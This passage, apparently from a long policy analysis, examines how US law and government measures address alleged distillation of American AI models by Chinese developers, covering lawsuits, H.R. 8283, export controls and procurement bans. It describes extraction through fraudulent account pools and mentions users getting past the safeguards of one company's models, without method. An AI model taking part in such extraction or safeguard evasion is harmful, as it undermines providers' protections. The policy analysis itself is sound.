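Nobody outside Z.AI knows which is closer, so the safety case against distillation is only as strong as the evidence that distillation speeds Chinese developers up. The American companies still have a practical reason to concentrate on distillation, because they can make their own models harder to learn from but cannot make a developer in Beijing test its models before releasing them.

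## What the law says and what the two governments did after September

No American law bans distillation, which a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne described as "not illegal". A company suing a Chinese developer has to rely on a law written for another purpose, and each of the obvious candidates covers only part of what the American companies complain about. None of these companies appears to have sued any of the six developers in the joint advisory.

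### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. OpenAI's ban on building competing models is clear enough, but when a developer goes through a transfer station, only the station's operator accepts OpenAI's terms, perhaps under a false name. OpenAI would have to sue the operator, or argue that the developer knowingly induced the operator to break the agreement.

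Loss is hard to prove too, because the distiller usually paid for its requests. To claim for lost business, OpenAI, for example, would have to show how many customers it lost to Kimi and how many of them would have stayed if Moonshot had trained on something else.

Copyright law might also override the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. A distiller could argue that OpenAI, which assigns its output to customers, is also using its terms to control the copying of material that belongs to others. The comparison is imperfect because Bright Data collected pages that anyone could see, while a distiller needs an account.

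### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue over information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret and someone acquired it by improper means. Misrepresentation counts as improper, but reverse engineering does not.

Ordinary answers are hard to call secret, since Anthropic sells them to customers worldwide who are free to publish them. Protected reasoning is much more likely to qualify as a trade secret. Anthropic encrypts it, and the defences it introduced in the autumn would help to show that it takes reasonable steps to keep the reasoning secret. It also alleges that distillers used false accounts to obtain the reasoning. Acquiring a secret improperly is enough to break the Act, so Anthropic could win without proving that anyone had trained a model on the reasoning, though the damages would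 probably depend on whether someone had.

One appeal decision might help Anthropic argue that Claude's ordinary answers are trade secrets. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), competitors had used a robot to collect more than 43 million quotes from an insurance database, though anyone could look up individual quotes for free. The court held that the collection as a whole could still be a trade secret, and that taking so much of it by machine could be improper. Anthropic could try the same argument about the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba. However, it is less clear what the secret would be, because Compulife's database existed before anyone copied it, whereas Claude composes each answer for the customer who asks.

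### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, forbids people to use a computer without authorisation or to enter parts of it that are off limits to them. A victim can sue if its losses, including the cost of investigating, reach $5,000 in a year. Because the offence is the access itself, the plaintiff does not have to prove what the defendant did with the information.

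In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to look at information do not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by looking at it for a forbidden purpose. A distiller with a working account can argue in its defence that it did only this.

The claim is much stronger once the provider has revoked the distiller's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the law by continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Anthropic says that when it banned the first pool of accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool. If Anthropic had also told Alibaba in writing not to use Claude, the use of the second pool would look much like what Power Ventures did.

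Stolen API keys would make an even clearer case, but mainly against the operators of the transfer stations.

### Copyright

Copyright is the weakest of the four claims. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded that year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the response. Even if GPT's answers were copyrighted, OpenAI's agreement would assign the copyright to the customer, so the company OpenAI sued might be the owner.

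A Chinese court could rule differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an image made with an AI model, but it gave the copyright to the person who had used the model, so a similar ruling would not help OpenAI much.

American AI companies might not want to win such a case anyway. A distiller would plead fair use, the defence that worked for Anthropic in 2025 against authors who objected to training on their books. The best precedent against the distiller is probably *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which a judge rejected that defence because Ross had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. Ross appealed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to hope it wins, since authors and publishers say that AI models compete with them too.

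### Reaching a defendant in China

American companies have won lawsuits against Chinese companies before. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, for taking its trade secrets, and in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed damages for Hytera's sales around the world because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. Moonshot offers Kimi to American customers, so a court might well treat it similarly. Even if an American company won, damages would probably be harder to collect from DeepSeek, which has few obvious assets outside China, than from Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and a large cloud business abroad.

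The main reason to sue would be to get evidence. Each side in an American case can demand the other's documents, and Moonshot's training data would settle most of what is in dispute. But China's Data Security Law requires government approval before anyone gives a foreign court data stored in China. Moonshot could also demand Anthropic's logs and ask how Anthropic had linked the accounts to Moonshot and what it had trained Claude on. I suspect these drawbacks are a large part of why the companies have preferred to close accounts and lobby Washington, though none of them has explained the choice.

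An American company could in theory sue in China. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden businesses to use fraud or get round technical protections to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. This fits the accusations rather well, and it weakens the Commerce Ministry's claim that they have no legal basis. A Chinese judge would still have to accept that a model's answers are the provider's data, and that a company which refuses to serve China deserves protection there. Such a complaint would also test whether Chinese officials will honour the offer they made in Chengdu in July to act against intellectual-property theft.

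### A bill against extraction

The false accounts are easier to punish than the training, because an investigator who finds 5,000 accounts opened with false details can prove fraud without seeing anyone's training data. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that Washington should sanction Chinese developers for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation itself. Fedasiuk writes that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because anyone with access to a model's output can turn it into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of everyone else.

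The main bill in Congress goes further. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to train or improve another model. Using fraudulent credentials or evading regional limits would qualify, but breaching terms that forbid training on the output would be enough by itself. A foreign developer could open an account in its own name, pay its bills, and still commit an "attack". Private companies would therefore decide, in contracts they can rewrite at any time, what exposes a foreign competitor to federal sanctions.

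The bill also applies beyond China. Its "entities of concern" include companies based in China and Russia, and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. The definition would cover a London start-up that trained a model on Claude's answers, but not a San Francisco start-up that did the same. The bill excludes open-weight models, so it would not cover Moonshot's alleged use of gpt-oss-20b, which the joint advisory cites against the company.

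As introduced, the bill requires little evidence. Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, coordination, focus on particular skills, and timing relative to the development of another model. Anthropic relied on roughly the same signs in February. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, but it could not reveal a provider's confidential information without permission, and the bill does not require it to publish the evidence for each name. A listed company could be unable to answer the charge, as the six companies say they are now.

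The penalties are also weaker than they look. The president could freeze an attacker's property but would not have to. Officials would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, within 210 days of the bill becoming law. But this vote covers only attacks that the government identifies after finishing its first assessment, for which it has 180 days. If it took them all, it would have

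210 − 180 = 30 days

in which to catch somebody new. Nothing in the joint advisory would trigger the vote.

H.R. 8283 would let AI companies report distillation to the Commerce Department in confidence. Anthropic asked Congress in June to protect companies from antitrust law when they share information with each other, but the bill would not do that.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, sponsored a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. Under it, the standards agency NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. That definition may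 be the most useful part of the bill, since the companies, the agencies and H.R. 8283 all define such attacks slightly differently.

Harrigan told Johnson that China may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind, at 5% to 10% of the American cost, until the American market falters and China can overtake the US. But distillation makes imitating cheaper than leading whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it.

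### Where each measure stands

| Measure | Purpose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Name foreign extractors and allow sanctions on them | House committee approved it in April; no vote by the full House reported |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards against distillation | Sponsors announced it on 22 October; no vote reported |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Keep Chinese models out of federal agencies | Introduced on 1 October; no vote reported |
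| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Keep Chinese models, and models derived from them, out of the Defense Department | Still a proposal in mid-October |
| Controls on foreign access to Claude Fable 5 | Respond to weaknesses in its safeguards | Imposed on 12 June, lifted on 30 June |
| Rule on AI chips in foreign data centres | Stop Chinese developers from training abroad | In force since 19 November |

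Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Section 1651 has the best chance because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The last two became law on 23 December 2024 and 18 December 2025.

Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 in mid-November.

### The Entity List and sanctions

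The US government does not need a new law to put a developer on the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company American goods, software or technology must first get a licence, which the Commerce Department often refuses. A listing does not stop Americans from downloading the company's models.

Being listed by the Commerce Department has not stopped Z.AI from developing good models. The department listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, before anyone had accused it of distillation. The joint advisory accuses Z.AI of distilling Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report written with the House China committee, NIST has identified a Z.AI model as the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking.

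A panel of officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The ground for listing DeepSeek was again different. It was accused of contributing to China's military and intelligence, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*.

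The US has taken two measures against Alibaba, neither of them over distillation. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon named Alibaba a "Chinese military company" in June, and that Alibaba rejected the label. On 24 November the Commerce Department announced that it was adding seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The other six are linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. The department cited a "significant risk" that the seven would divert advanced chips, but did not allege that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points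 out.

None of the six developers appears to have been listed or sanctioned over distillation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no such listing as of 15 October. On 20 October China's Commerce Ministry protested against new American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, which leaves some doubt about the period after Zhou's finding. But Hansen was still calling for Entity List action against the accused developers on 15 November, and on 20 November the House committees recommended that the government impose costs on "illicit extraction". Both recommendations suggest that the October measures had not already done this.

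Treasury sanctions of the kind Scott Bessent threatened in July would be more severe than a listing, because they can freeze a company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 may already provide a legal basis. It allows sanctions on foreigners who commit significant thefts of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. Officials would first have to decide that what Moonshot took was a trade secret, which raises the earlier difficulty about ordinary answers.

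It is uncertain whether sanctions could stop Americans from using Kimi. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions, which H.R. 8283 would also use, exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Courts relied on this exemption in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Model weights that anyone can download for free might also be exempt, but no court seems to have decided this. A paid contract with Moonshot for access to Kimi would be easier to forbid.

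### Controlling access to American models

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of American models themselves by sending Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export something other companies may still export without one. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get past their safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls the letter the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The Biden administration had issued a broader rule covering weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

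The letter was not about distillation and would be a very crude defence against it. An AI company cannot easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, and Anthropic's paying customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days along with any distillers.

Identity checks would be a more precise tool. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The rule, which does not appear to have been finalised, covered renting computers, not buying answers from a model. Extending it to APIs would make it harder for a transfer station to open thousands of accounts, though the station could still buy or borrow real people's identities. H.R. 8283, as introduced, would not require such checks. For now each AI company decides how much to ask, and a company with strict checks risks losing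 customers to less strict competitors.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suggested in October that the companies' own defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene soon, Zhou reports. His comment was personal, not official policy, but it fits what the government has done.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

Another approach is to reduce the reward for distilling by refusing to buy the resulting models. Under the China FIREWALL Act, federal agencies could not buy or use models from "foreign entities of concern" and would have to remove any they already had. They also could not buy software built on such a model, so an American company with a product built on Qwen would have to replace the model or give up its federal customers. The Act includes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

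Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill applies only to the Defense Department. It covers ten Chinese companies by name, including all of the six in the joint advisory except StepFun. It also covers models "substantially derived" from those companies' models, and distillation is one way of deriving a model, according to Zhou's description of the section.

Depending on what "substantially" means, this might force the Pentagon to stop using American models such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron, because their makers lawfully distilled DeepSeek-R1. The senators presumably want to prevent a supplier from renaming DeepSeek's model and selling it as American. But CTGT's experiment with DeepSeek's censorship suggests that training on a model's answers does not necessarily pass on its faults, so a ban on every distilled model would exclude some harmless ones.

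Enforcement would be difficult as well. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. They warn that models are harder to trace because anyone can download, adapt and rename them. The link between Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi, for example, came out only because a user noticed Kimi's name in the software. If a supplier had only trained its model on Kimi's answers, the link would be even harder to detect.

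Neither measure is specific to distillation. A federal agency would have to stop using a Chinese model even if the model's developer had never sent Claude a request.

### The chip rule and its first effects

Chinese developers could not import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres outside China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires licences meant to stop this, and makes data centres and chip exporters investigate who owns or controls their customers. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had used banned chips in Thailand. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the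 licences.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee and co-sponsored H.R. 8283, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The rule does not depend on any finding about distillation, but it limits what a distiller can do with an American model's answers, because the student model still has to be trained somewhere.

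A week after the rule took effect, there were some signs of how it might combine with the companies' own defences. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but had not done so, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

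This evidence comes from people who know the Chinese companies' plans, not from their American accusers, and it supports the view that Z.AI was relying on American outputs for its next flagship model. But it is thin, because only one unnamed person connects the delay to the safeguards, and only "partly", and large models are often late. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says the new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match the performance of models with two to three trillion. If that is right, Z.AI still had ways to improve its models.

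### Shenzhen

The chip rule took effect during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi met. In the spring and summer, by contrast, the administration had seemed anxious not to upset relations before a meeting between the two presidents.

The talks covered AI, but apparently produced nothing on distillation. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account stressed keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. The presidents may have thought an argument about API accounts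 was too minor compared with AI weapons, or too likely to spoil the meeting.

China does not appear to have taken any countermeasure that it links to distillation. The Commerce Ministry's September threat covered only action taken in the name of fighting distillation, and Washington has since given other reasons for its actions. It listed Alibaba's subsidiary over chip diversion and restricted data centres to limit training. Beijing may see these measures as part of the same campaign, but the wording of its threat does not commit it to responding.

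Beijing might also restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, which the House committees write it has reportedly considered. This would resemble Anthropic's regional limits more than a trade sanction. It would hurt the American start-ups that wrote to Trump in July asking him to keep those models available. It would also weaken the Commerce Ministry's complaint that regional limits are unfair and its claim that China is more open than the United States.
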